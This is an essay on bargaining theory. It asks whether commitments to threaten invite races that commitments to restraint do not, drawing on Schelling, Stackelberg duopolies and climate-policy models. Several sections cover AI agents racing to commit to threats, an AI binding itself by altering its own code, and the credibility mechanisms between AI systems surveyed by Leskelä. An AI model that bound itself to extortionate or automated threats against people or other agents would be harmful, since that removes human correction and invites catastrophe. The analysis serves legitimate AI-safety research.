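# Do commitments to threaten invite a race that commitments to restraint do not?

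## Commitments, threats and restraint

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a visible step that either fixes what a party will do later or penalizes it for doing otherwise. In a commitment race, each party commits earlier than would be best for all, to avoid being second. Economists and strategists have studied commitments since the 1950s, mostly with wage talks and nuclear deterrence in mind. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have worried that AI systems bargaining with one another could rush into commitments that end in disaster. Rivals have reason to hurry when committing to threats, because the first to visibly bind itself can lock in the better share of a bargain, but a party that commits to restraint seems to gain nothing by being early.

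### Binding and being seen

To be more than an announcement, a commitment has to bind the person who makes it, and the other side has to see that it binds. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who would forfeit a large bet by raising his offer. The buyer has "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly changed" his own incentives, so the seller can only take the offer or leave it.

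An announcement that does not bind the party making it is a bluff. A secret commitment is worse, because it gives up freedom without gaining influence. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev illustrates this in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) with the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. An atomic explosion on Soviet soil sets the device off, nobody can stop it, and the Soviets have not told the Americans that it exists.

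Most real commitments bind only up to a point. A party's revocation cost is what it loses by backing out. Union leaders who persuade their members that any wage below $2 is a failure may lose their posts if they settle for less. Schelling reads such agitation as a way of raising the leaders' revocation cost where management can see it. He also thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit. They can try many methods, but most are ambiguous or only occasionally available.

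Commitments also differ in who has to agree to them and in what triggers them. A party can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one, such as a contract, needs the consent of several parties. An unconditional commitment fixes an action whatever the others do, and a conditional one makes the action depend on what they do. Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because a party only has to do something that is hard to reverse. Unilateral conditional commitments are harder to construct, because they bind a party to a whole pattern of responses, but they can do more, and several together can work like a treaty. For example, a number of US states have each passed a law giving their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, and each law takes effect only once enough other states have done the same.

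### Two kinds of threat, two kinds of restraint

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies. A deterrent threat is meant to stop the other side from changing the existing situation, and a compellent threat is meant to make it do or hand over something new. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes the two by who has to move first. If I park my car across your path, I deter you, because I can sit there indefinitely and you have to decide whether to collide. To compel me to leave, you would have to drive at me so fast that you could no longer stop. The Western garrison in Berlin deterred in the same way as the parked car, because it only had to stay where it was.

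Compelling usually means starting to inflict harm and stopping when the other side gives in. For example, a landlord who wants a tenant out turns off the water and electricity. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied policy. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew, and they did. Unlike deterrent threats, compellent threats also need a deadline.

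A restraint commitment is a commitment not to use a harmful or exploitative option that one has. It is unconditional if it holds whatever the other side does. For example, a homeowner entitled to build a wall that would darken the house next door might register a covenant never to build it. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) describes a country that is close to acquiring a surprise-attack weapon its enemy could not answer. The country may have reason to forswear the weapon publicly, because a frightened enemy might otherwise strike while it still can. Timing matters a good deal here because of the enemy's fear, not because the enemy might forswear the weapon first.

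Conditional restraint is a commitment to hold back as long as the other side does the same. The homeowner's covenant might lapse if the neighbour builds a wall of his own. Two countries might each agree to keep troops off an island as long as the other does too. Schelling notes that if neither can make a convincing promise, they may have to destroy the island's military usefulness. The condition is then unnecessary, because neither side has a military reason to occupy the island.

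Slantchev points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. A threatener who expects to be obeyed therefore expects no burden, while someone who promises restraint gives up the option to act exactly when the arrangement works. This is one reason to expect less eagerness about restraint, even before anyone asks who goes first.

Threats and restraint are not as separate as the labels suggest, however. Every threat contains an assurance, the promise that compliance will be met with restraint. "One more step and I shoot" deters nobody who expects to be shot anyway. In Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the 1966 book, the victim's pain has to appear contingent on what the victim does. A small game in *The Strategy of Conflict* shows what happens when the assurance is missing:

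- Column can choose an option worth 5 to him, and Row wants him to choose another.
- Row threatens a reply that would cut Column's payoff from 5 to 1.
- Unfortunately for Row, that same reply is also his own best answer if Column complies, and it would leave Column with 0.

The threat alone fails because Column gets 1 by defying it and 0 by complying. It works only if Row also promises not to make the reply that leaves Column with 0, so that Column gets 4 by complying. Row therefore has to commit to both harm and restraint, and any account in which only one of these commitments rewards haste has to explain such cases.

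### When being first starts a race

First-mover advantage is a party's payoff from committing first minus its payoff if the rival commits first. In a crisis game in Slantchev's notes, two states each choose whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5. Without commitments, in the solution Slantchev thinks most reasonable, each state escalates one time in five and has an expected payoff of −0.2. If one state first makes itself unable to back down, and the other sees this, the other must choose between −1 and −5. It gives way, and the committed state gets 1. The committed state would have got −1 if its rival had committed first, so the first-mover advantage is 2.

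An advantage of 2 does not by itself create a race. If only one side can commit, it has no rival to beat. Schelling imagines a population in which only some people regard the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Those people win their bargains with everyone else, who cannot make a rival commitment. If both sides can commit and each instantly sees what the other has done, both will rush to speak first, but the rush ends as soon as one of them speaks. The other sees that the terms are settled, and they make the deal.

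Problems arise when a party can act before learning what its rival has done. In Schelling's example, the same two people bargain by letter, and a commitment binds when it is signed but stays unknown to the other person until the post arrives. Both may therefore sign incompatible commitments, which are binding positions that cannot all be satisfied, and the result is conflict or deadlock. Waiting for the post would avoid this, but the person who waits might find that the other has already committed.

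With Slantchev's payoffs, the temptation to burn one's bridges depends on p, the chance that the rival has already done so secretly. Burning yields 1 − 6p on average, and holding off yields −0.2 − 0.8p if an uncommitted rival stays uncommitted. Burning is better whenever p is below 3/13, or about 23%. If the rival might still commit later, holding off is worth less and the threshold rises. Two parties who each think the other probably has not committed yet can therefore both burn their bridges and get −5 each.

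The same calculation also gives each side a reason not to rush. Once p is high enough, committing without knowing whether the other side has is a bad bet. Schelling likewise notes that recognising that both might commit at once deters them from committing. So even when the first-mover advantage is large, neither side may rush.

### From Schelling to the "commitment race"

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it at work. The political setting also helped. According to the historian Philippe Fontaine, the question that dominated policy discussion in the mid-1950s was how the United States could demonstrate its commitment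 to the "free world". Schelling's 1956 essay, which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, already describes the advantage of making the first firm offer and the stalemate when two offers cross in the post, but it does not use the phrase "commitment race".

The name "commitment races" comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Kokotajlo wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016, and later corrected the date to 2009. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat once it knows about it, and makes one if it expects the victim to yield. Kokotajlo concludes that the agent will want to commit as soon as possible, possibly before it has thought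 enough to commit well.

Kokotajlo also changed what "first" means. In Schelling's examples, it mostly depends on when commitments are made and when messages arrive. For Kokotajlo, an agent is first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. By this definition, two AI systems that have never exchanged a message could be in a race if each can reason about what the other is likely to do. Learning more about a rival then becomes a risk, because an agent may discover a commitment to which it would have to submit. Schelling had similarly noticed that nobody can deter a bargainer from committing if letters cannot reach him.

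Kokotajlo labelled his claims as weakly held and ended by saying he was not certain the problem was big. But in September 2020 he added that he thought it was among the most important things to be thinking about. In April 2025 the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) offered a solution, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

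### Handing the commitment to a machine

An automated commitment is carried out by a machine without a new human decision. The idea is older than AI. Slantchev mentions trade rules that automatically impose retaliatory tariffs when another country subsidises its exports, and Khrushchev's claim that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. He also gives the standard objection that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite, and full automation then guarantees disaster.

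An AI system that can read an inspection report could apply a commitment with many conditions and exceptions, whereas a trip-wire responds to one event. It could also act at once, leaving little time to correct a mistake, and it might not reconsider. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, both sides would like to find a way out of it, and that a visible way out weakens the threat from the start. A machine with no discretion removes the way out. Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI could easily bind itself to a threat, because it could "just alter the code". People mostly can't bind themselves like this. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to it.

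Altering an AI system's code can bind it to a commitment, but this does not show others that the code has changed or that nothing else in the system will override the change. This is the main difficulty in Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI systems. Leskelä examines ways AI systems might make their commitments credible to one another in a multipolar scenario, where several powerful systems exist and none dominates, and finds a serious weakness in each.

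| Mechanism | How it would work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each system inspects the other's code or internal structure | Trained systems are opaque, and one could rig its surroundings before the inspection |
| Arbitrator | A far larger system, built jointly, checks each party's intentions | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Network of trust | A and C both trust B, who vouches for each to the other | It extends trust that already exists and creates little |
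| Simple automatic device | A trigger so plain that outsiders can see how it works | It cannot express complex terms, and surprises can set it off |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives bargains on a party's behalf | The delegate may be as hard to read as the party that sent it |
| Reputation | Parties keep their word for the sake of future dealings | A party can behave well until the stakes are high enough to cheat |

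The arbitrator shows how hard the problem might be, since extra computing power may not be enough to read another mind. Researchers have the full wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons and still mostly cannot explain what the worm does. In the table, the crude devices are the easiest for outsiders to verify, and the complex conditions that AI is supposed to make possible are the hardest. Leskelä argues from analogy and existing theory, with no experiments on AI systems, so these are reasons for doubt rather than measured failures.

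Leskelä expects cooperative commitments to be more feasible between AI systems than extortion. Verifying a complicated commitment takes work from both sides, which a partner in a mutually beneficial deal has reason to do and the target of a threat has reason to refuse. She makes an exception for simple commitment devices, which suit destructive threats well but complex agreements badly. The argument is plausible but depends heavily on the target's refusal. Schelling had already warned that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threat is already binding. The threatener has to know that the target is unreachable before committing.

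Two questions follow. The first is whether threats reward the party that commits first in a way that restraint does not, even after counting the assurance that every threat contains. The second is whether the danger of automated commitments comes from the race, or whether a machine that carries out a threat without a fresh human decision would be just as dangerous if nobody had hurried to build it.

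## The case that threats reward the first to commit and restraint does not

Schelling's example of a house sale shows how much a buyer can gain by committing first. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller accepts it.

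This works only if the penalty is large enough. At a price just above $16,000 the buyer would still gain almost $4,000 from the purchase, so losing the bet has to cost him at least that much. With a $2,000 bet he would still pay up to $18,000, and a seller who knew about the bet could hold out for nearly that price.

The seller can use the same tactic. If he first binds himself to take no less than $19,000, the buyer pays it, because a gain of $1,000 is better than nothing. The buyer gains $4,000 if he commits first and $1,000 if the seller does, a first-mover advantage of $3,000. The seller's advantage is also $3,000, the gap between the two prices. Each commitment is in effect a threat to call off a deal that would benefit both of them. This assumes that each sees the other's commitment at once.

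Committing first is worth less if the other side can undo the commitment. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he might accept a modest sum from the seller to cancel the bet. The buyer and seller would then haggle again. In a footnote on two drivers who both want the right of way, Schelling describes a commitment that is harder to undo. The first driver to become fully and visibly insured has no reason to avoid an accident, so the other driver has to yield. The other driver can't copy the move, because no company will insure him now.

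### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two standard games make it easier to compare threats with restraint. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or insist on the right of way. Each gets 3 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that party gets 4 and the other gets 0.

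The table shows what a party earns by committing first, and what it earns if its rival makes the same commitment first.

| Commitment | Earned by committing first | Earned if the rival commits first | First-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: insist | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken: yield | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate whatever the other does | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate if the other does, otherwise defect | 3 | 3 | 0 |

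A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the rival to choose between yielding for 2 and crashing for 0, so the rival yields. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident. The committed driver has given up that chance and left it to the rival. A driver who commits to yielding lets the rival choose between 3 for yielding too and 4 for insisting, so the rival insists. The driver who committed would have done better to wait.

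Unconditional restraint does even worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A party scores higher by defecting whatever the other party does, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A party that has bound itself to cooperate therefore invites its rival to defect. It ends up with 0, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had made a commitment.

*Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games* (McAdams, 2011) shows that if each of two players has an action that is better whatever the other does, the outcome is the same whoever moves first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that outcome is mutual defection, so changing the order of moves alone does not help. To escape it, a party has to make its action depend on the other's.

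Suppose that one party visibly binds itself to cooperate if its rival cooperates and to defect otherwise. The rival gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The party that commits first must act last, because it has to see what its rival does. Both gain 2 compared with mutual defection, whichever of them commits. Each therefore has a reason to want such a commitment, and not to delay it if time is short, but neither has a reason to race the other to make it. This assumes that only one of them makes its cooperation conditional, since two commitments that each wait for the other raise separate problems.

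Some experimental evidence suggests that having one party go first can help both. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can in theory be sustained under the same conditions whether the players move in turn or at the same time. But in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens found that moving in turn raised the cooperation rate by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. When the incentives were very low or very high, people cooperated very little or a great deal regardless of the order of moves. They point out that moving in turn leaves the players less uncertain about each other. Their experiment varied the order of moves but not the power to commit, so it supports the calculation only indirectly.

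### Wanting to lead and wanting to follow

Economists have studied much the same question in markets with two firms. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg pointed out that firms care whether they lead or follow, and that both often want the same role. Which role they want depends on what they are choosing.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and it sells for 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can visibly fix its output first, it makes 6, and the other's best reply is to make only 3, because making more would lower the price too much. The leader then earns 18 and the follower 9, so each firm would much rather lead. If both rush to lead and make 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything, much as two drivers who both refuse to yield will crash. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme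 and Hurkens, 2004) calls the possible fight over the leading role a "Stackelberg war".

Firms that set prices for similar but not identical products want the opposite. In a simple version of van Damme and Hurkens's model, production is free, and each firm sells 100 units, minus its own price, plus 0.8 times its rival's price. Their formulas then give the following results:

- If the firms choose at the same time, both charge about 83 and earn 6,944.
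- If one firm leads, it charges about 103 and earns 7,206.
- The firm that follows charges about 91 and earns 8,313.

The leader charges more because it knows the follower will raise its price in response. The follower raises its price by less, so it wins some of the leader's customers. The first-mover advantage is therefore about −1,107. Van Damme and Hurkens cite several earlier papers for this preference for moving second, including Gal-Or (1985).

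The pattern in these two examples is more general. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2003) compares leading and following in games between two identical firms. It assumes that there is a single symmetric equilibrium and that each firm's payoff from its best response either always rises or always falls as the other firm's choice increases. Under these assumptions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have if both had moved at once. So either both firms want to go second or both want to go first.

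The analogy with threats and restraint is fairly close. A firm that produces a large output takes sales from its rival and dares it to respond in kind. Setting a high price leaves the rival room to profit and exposes the firm to undercutting, so it amounts to restraint toward the rival, though not toward customers. The price leader earns less than the follower but more than if nobody had led, whereas an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma ends up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Going first with restraint can therefore be worthwhile, although letting the other side go first is better still.

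Van Damme and Hurkens use a timing game that Hamilton and Slutsky introduced in 1990 to work out which firm leads when both prefer to follow. Each firm either sets its price early or waits, and a firm that waits can see any price its rival has already set. If both wait, they set prices at the same time and miss the gains from having a leader. Van Damme and Hurkens suppose that one firm has lower production costs, and they ask which firm runs the greater risk by waiting. The high-cost firm has more to gain from following, so it is more willing to wait, and the low-cost firm leads. In an earlier paper, they had found that the low-cost firm also leads when firms choose quantities, although in that case both firms want to lead.

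Schelling had already remarked in 1956 that price leadership may be an unprofitable distinction, which small firms evade and the large one has to take on. He was writing about firms' size and van Damme and Hurkens about their costs, but the pattern is similar, and it suggests that firms are not racing to lead on price.

But waiting has dangers too. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two firms that can each enter a market, where the first entrant's efforts also benefit the second. Each firm waits in the hope of following, and they enter much too late. If restraint has the same structure, the danger is that nobody commits to it, rather than that everybody commits too soon, as with threats.

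### What a threat costs if it works

Besides the order of moves, the case rests on a difference mentioned in the first section. A threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. A calculation in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* shows how much the risk of failure matters to someone making a threat.

A threatener gets 1 if the target complies and 0 if the target defies it and nothing further happens. Suppose that carrying out the threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 9, and let P be the chance that the threat fails for reasons outside the threatener's control. If the threatener is certain to carry out a failed threat, making it is worth 1 − P − 9P on average, or 1 − 10P. With no risk of failure, the threat is worth 1, however bad the punishment would be for both sides. At a 2% risk it is worth 0.8, at 10% it is worth nothing, and at 20% it loses 1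 on average.

So the threat looks nearly free to someone who is confident that it will work. A larger threat need not cost more either. In the 1956 essay, Schelling writes that a threat is too large only if its size makes the target stop believing in it. But confidence is easy to get wrong here. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling lists several ways a threat can fail:

- The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants.
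- The message may not get through.
- The target may be unable to comply.
- The target may already have committed itself without the threatener knowing.

If many parties are rushing to commit, the last of these becomes more likely, so a threatener who ignores the race will underestimate P.

A threatener who does take failure seriously can instead threaten only a chance of punishment. Suppose that the target gets 0 by complying, 1 by getting away with defiance, and −4 if the threatener punishes it. Any chance of punishment above one in five then makes defiance worse for the target than complying. If the threatener commits to punishing with a probability of 25%, and the threat still has a 20% chance of failing, the threat is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 9 = 0.35, compared with −1 when punishment was certain to follow defiance. So threats can remain attractive even when the risk of failure is considerable,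 provided that the threatener can commit to a chance of punishment and the target believes it.

By contrast, a party in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose promise of conditional restraint succeeds gets 3 instead of the 4 it could have taken by defecting on a cooperator. Any excess in the promise is also wasted, because the party has to deliver it, whereas a party whose threat succeeds never has to carry out the excess. Schelling notes that a lottery can shrink a promise too. If the only favour a party can offer is larger than necessary, it can offer a chance of the favour instead.

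A commitment that looks like a promise of restraint can also reward whoever makes it first, which is awkward for the claimed asymmetry. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that a party commits to cooperating only 40% of the time if its rival cooperates, and never if its rival defects. The rival gets 1.2 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the committed party gets 3.6 on average. If the rival had made this commitment first, the payoffs would be reversed, so the first-mover advantage is 2.4, which is more than the advantage of insisting in Chicken.

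Conditional restraint, as used here, means holding back as long as the rival does. This promise does not meet that definition, because the party defects six times out of ten on a rival that always cooperates. The rival accepts these terms only because the party would otherwise be certain to defect, so the promise is part of a threat. If the party instead promised to match its rival fully, both would get 3 and neither would care who had promised first.

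The same reasoning applies to the assurance inside every threat, which is the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. The threatener has to give this assurance in time for the target to act on it, so in that sense a race to threaten also hurries some promises of restraint. But the threatener gains by being first because it obtains a concession, and a promise not to harm someone obtains none if it comes without a demand. The reward for haste therefore comes from claiming better terms than the rival gets. Some commitments that contain a good deal of restraint include such a claim, and counting them as restraint would make the asymmetry look weaker than it is.

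### When the target commits first

One objection is that the target of a threat can protect itself by committing first to refuse. Schelling thought the best defence was to carry out the forbidden act before anyone could make the threat, and the next best was to commit to it. For example, a police officer with numbered tickets that nobody can erase writes down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, who then has nothing to gain by threatening the officer. Similarly, some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. If the target has already committed, a threatener who goes ahead anyway only makes the disaster certain.

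This defence shows that a threatener cannot count on winning, but it works only if the target commits first, so the target also has a reason to hurry. With the payoffs above, the target gets 1 if it visibly commits to refusing before the threatener commits, and 0 if the threatener is first. Its first-mover advantage is therefore 1, the same as the threatener's. In Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem*, the would-be victim likewise escapes only by credibly committing first not to give in. A commitment to refuse is not a restraint commitment, because the target gives up the option of conceding but keeps every option it has of doing harm.

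A party may hurry even when it has no wish to go first. In an invented example from McAdams, the US Department of Energy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) each choose whether to fund research on batteries or on solar power. The Department of Energy prefers to fund batteries whatever DARPA does, but it most wants DARPA to fund solar. DARPA prefers to fund the same project as the Department of Energy, ideally batteries. If they choose at the same time, both fund batteries, which is DARPA's favourite outcome. If the Department of Energy could go first, it would fund solar, because DARPA would follow and the Department would be better off than if both funded batteries.

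DARPA can prevent this by requesting its funds now instead of next year. It then has to choose its project too early to react to the Department of Energy's choice, so the Department of Energy has no reason to fund solar. DARPA does no better by moving early than it would if both chose at the same time. It moves early only to stop the Department of Energy from going first. McAdams adds that this works only if DARPA can show in advance that it will move early. In a version of the game where it can't, the Department of Energy may succeed in going first.

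The target of a threat might also try to protect itself with conditional restraint. In Chicken, a driver could commit to yielding if the rival yields and insisting if the rival insists. The rival would then get 3 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so both would yield and get 3. But if the rival has already committed to insisting, the driver gets only 2. The driver therefore gains 1 by making its conditional commitment before the rival makes its threat, even though it asks for no more than it offers. This is an exception to the claim that nobody gains by committing to restraint early. The advantage disappears if the rival's only alternative is to make the same conditional commitment, because each driver then gets 3 whoever commits first.

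Many refusals involve no visible rush. Banks put time locks on their vaults, and Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a course grade once it was on record. The bank and the university bound themselves long before any particular robber or student turned up. They still benefit from having committed first, but an observer who looked only for two parties hurrying against each other would miss it. Some deterrent threats also leave much less to race for, because both sides can have one in place without the two conflicting.

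## The case that the stakes, not the kind of commitment, decide who races

On the opposing view, parties race to commit when they are dividing something and the first to commit can take more of it. This can happen with promises of restraint as well as with threats. If there is nothing to divide, two parties can threaten each other without either having a reason to go first.

### Threats that can both stand

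Suppose two neighbouring states each hold a province that the other would like. Each gets 3 if both keep what they have. A state that seizes the other's province gets 4 and leaves its victim with 1, but if the victim has visibly committed to retaliate, the attacker gets 0. In March, State A commits to retaliate if attacked, and in June, State B does the same. Both keep their provinces and get 3, as they would have if B had committed first, so the first-mover advantage is 0.

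B still has a reason not to wait too long, because A might attack before June. But B only has to commit before the attack, even if A has already committed. Unlike a commitment to insist in Chicken, A's threat does not make it harder for B to make its own threat.

This works only if the two states agree about who holds what. If both claim the same island and each commits to retaliating against any landing by the other, their commitments are incompatible, even though both would call them deterrent. A state could also use a threat of retaliation to take something. For example, A might commit to seizing B's province and to escalating if B retaliates. If B has not yet committed and would rather lose the province than fight a larger war, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If B has already committed to retaliating, A stays home and both get 3. A therefore gains 1 by committing before B, and B gains 2 by committing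 before A.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scheme in which deterrent threats are meant to coexist. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, two great powers would agree to grow in proportion to each other, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. They would need to observe each other's resources, prevent any single breach from being decisive, and care enough about future cooperation. Forethought compares this to the SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons, which relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other.

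Forethought worries that such a balance might be too fragile, because one power could secretly build the technology it needs to break away. Retaliation would then no longer protect the other power, and moving first would again bring an advantage.

### Racing to cut less

Restraint can also start a race if its terms are still open. Suppose two states must cut their combined emissions by 10 units. A state loses 1 for each unit it cuts, and each state loses 9 if they miss the target. If they share the work equally, each loses 5. But if one state first binds itself to cut 3 units and no more, the other loses 7 by cutting the rest and 9 by cutting nothing, so it cuts 7. The first state then loses only 3, which gives each state a reason to commit before the other.

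The first state loses 3, but it would have lost 7 if its rival had made the same commitment first. This first-mover advantage of 4 is twice the advantage of insisting in Chicken. If both states race to promise as little as possible, and commit to cutting only 3 before hearing from each other, they miss the target and lose 12 each, even though both promised to pollute less.

Similar incentives can arise without a fixed target. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) considers two countries that each benefit from the total cut in emissions but pay only for their own. One has another reason to cut, such as setting a good example, so it cuts more than its ordinary costs and benefits would justify. The other country then cuts less. According to the summary in *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003), total emissions fall by less than the first country's extra cut and may even rise. Hoel concluded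 that an environmental group might be unwise to push its government into cutting alone.

An example shows why a country might hurry to commit to a small cut. Suppose that a total cut of Q units is worth 12Q − Q²/2 to each country, and that a country pays q²/2 to cut q units itself. Each country's best reply is to cut half the difference between 12 and the other's cut. If neither commits, both cut 4 units. The table shows what happens if one country visibly commits first and the other then makes its best reply.

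| First country's commitment | Other country's cut | Total cut | First country's payoff | Other country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (it cuts 4) | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Cut 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Cut 2 | 5 | 7 | 57.5 | 47 |

The two countries are identical, so the first-mover advantage is the difference between their payoffs. It is −13.5 for a commitment to cut 6 and 10.5 for a commitment to cut 2. Neither country would rush to commit to the large cut, but both would like to be first to commit to the small one. If both commit to cutting 2 without seeing what the other has done, each gets 38, much less than if neither had committed.

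In this example the other country offsets only half of any change, so a larger cut by one country still reduces total emissions. Hoel's worst case, in which total emissions rise, requires further assumptions.

Countries may also start competing before they make any binding commitments. The climate agreements reached at Kyoto and Copenhagen left some binding commitments to later talks. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2010) argue that countries use such a delay to improve their bargaining positions, and that this raises emissions even after they reach an agreement. So an expected deal about restraint can lead parties to compete, although they are competing for bargaining position rather than racing to commit.

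In Brandt's model, a country might improve its position by convincing others that cutting emissions is expensive for it, because they would then cut more themselves. Saying so is not enough, because a low-cost country would say the same thing. To be believed, a high-cost country has to change its emissions so much that a low-cost country would not find it worthwhile to do the same.

### When early restraint pays

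A party can also gain by committing early to unconditional restraint. In a game called the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

Without a commitment, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is more likely than not to hunt it too. If one hunter visibly commits to the stag, the other will join in, because doing so yields 4 and hunting a hare yields 2. Unlike a rival in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other hunter gains nothing by exploiting the commitment. Two states deciding whether to mobilise may be in a Stag Hunt if each would rather stay at peace than attack a neighbour that has kept its army at home.

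Both hunters get 4 whichever of them commits, so there is no race. Each may even have a slight reason to let the other commit first. If there is a 10% chance that the other hunter does not hear about the commitment and goes after a hare, the committed hunter gets 3.6 on average and the other gets 3.8.

Early restraint can also benefit a country by giving others useful information. In another version of Brandt's model, cutting emissions costs the same everywhere, and one country privately learns that it is cheap. By making a large early cut, that country shows the others that cutting would be cheap for them too, so they cut more. However, the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from the others, and it may well expect too much. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize's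 value.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a much more dangerous situation, in which the United States is about to acquire AI systems that could give it lasting dominance over other countries. It isn't clear that AI could do this, but an adversary that believed its survival was at stake might attack before it was too late. The United States could therefore benefit from showing that it would not use such systems to threaten other countries' survival. Schelling's country that renounces a surprise-attack weapon is in much the same position.

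In one model, each side loses c if the adversary attacks preventively. If the adversary does not attack, an aggressive United States could gain V by dominating it, but would lose m for breaking its promise of restraint. The promise holds regardless of US intentions only if m is at least as large as V. For example, if V is 10 and m is 6, an aggressive United States would gain 4 by breaking its promise. If m is 12, it would lose 2, so the adversary has no reason to attack and neither side loses c.

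Spending money on a gesture doesn't help a state prove its restraint in this model, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an attack and would be willing to pay for the gesture too. A state's promise has to carry a penalty that applies only if the state breaks it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a country about to dominate the world might not care much about losing chips or about its reputation.

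They think restraint would be easier to demonstrate if adversaries were unsure whether AI could bring such dominance, or whether the United States would want to abuse it. A modest increase in confidence might then prevent an attack. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't claim that restraint is the best way to avoid a war.

The United States would have to promise restraint before the adversary decided to attack, but it wouldn't matter whether the adversary had already made a similar promise, so the United States would face a deadline rather than a race. However, Patell and Guest warn that if the United States can make binding promises, adversaries might coerce it into making more. The two sides would then bargain over how much restraint it has to promise, and each might want to commit to its own terms first.

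### Deals that are easiest to make early

Forethought makes a different argument for committing early. The United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which will win. Suppose that without a deal the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and that each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. If their odds are even, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble.

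It therefore takes only 200 units to make both of them as well off as they would be without a deal. The remaining 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, are the gains from making one. These gains shrink as the outcome becomes clearer:

- If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the gains are about 60% of the total.
- At 95%, they are about 37%.
- At 99%, they are less than 9%.

The odds could also move back towards even, but on average the gains fall over time, so both sides have a reason to make a deal soon. If the split of the gains is fixed, the side that is ahead may prefer to wait, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now. For given terms, neither side cares who proposed the deal, so this too looks like a deadline rather than a race.

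The terms may be worth racing for, though. At even odds, any split that leaves each side with more than 100 units is better for both than no deal. If one side first commits to accepting no less than 9,000 units, the other can get 1,000 by agreeing, which is ten times what it can expect without a deal. If both sides make this commitment, they can't agree, and each is left with a gamble worth 100. So the uncertainty that makes a deal so valuable also gives the two sides more to compete over.

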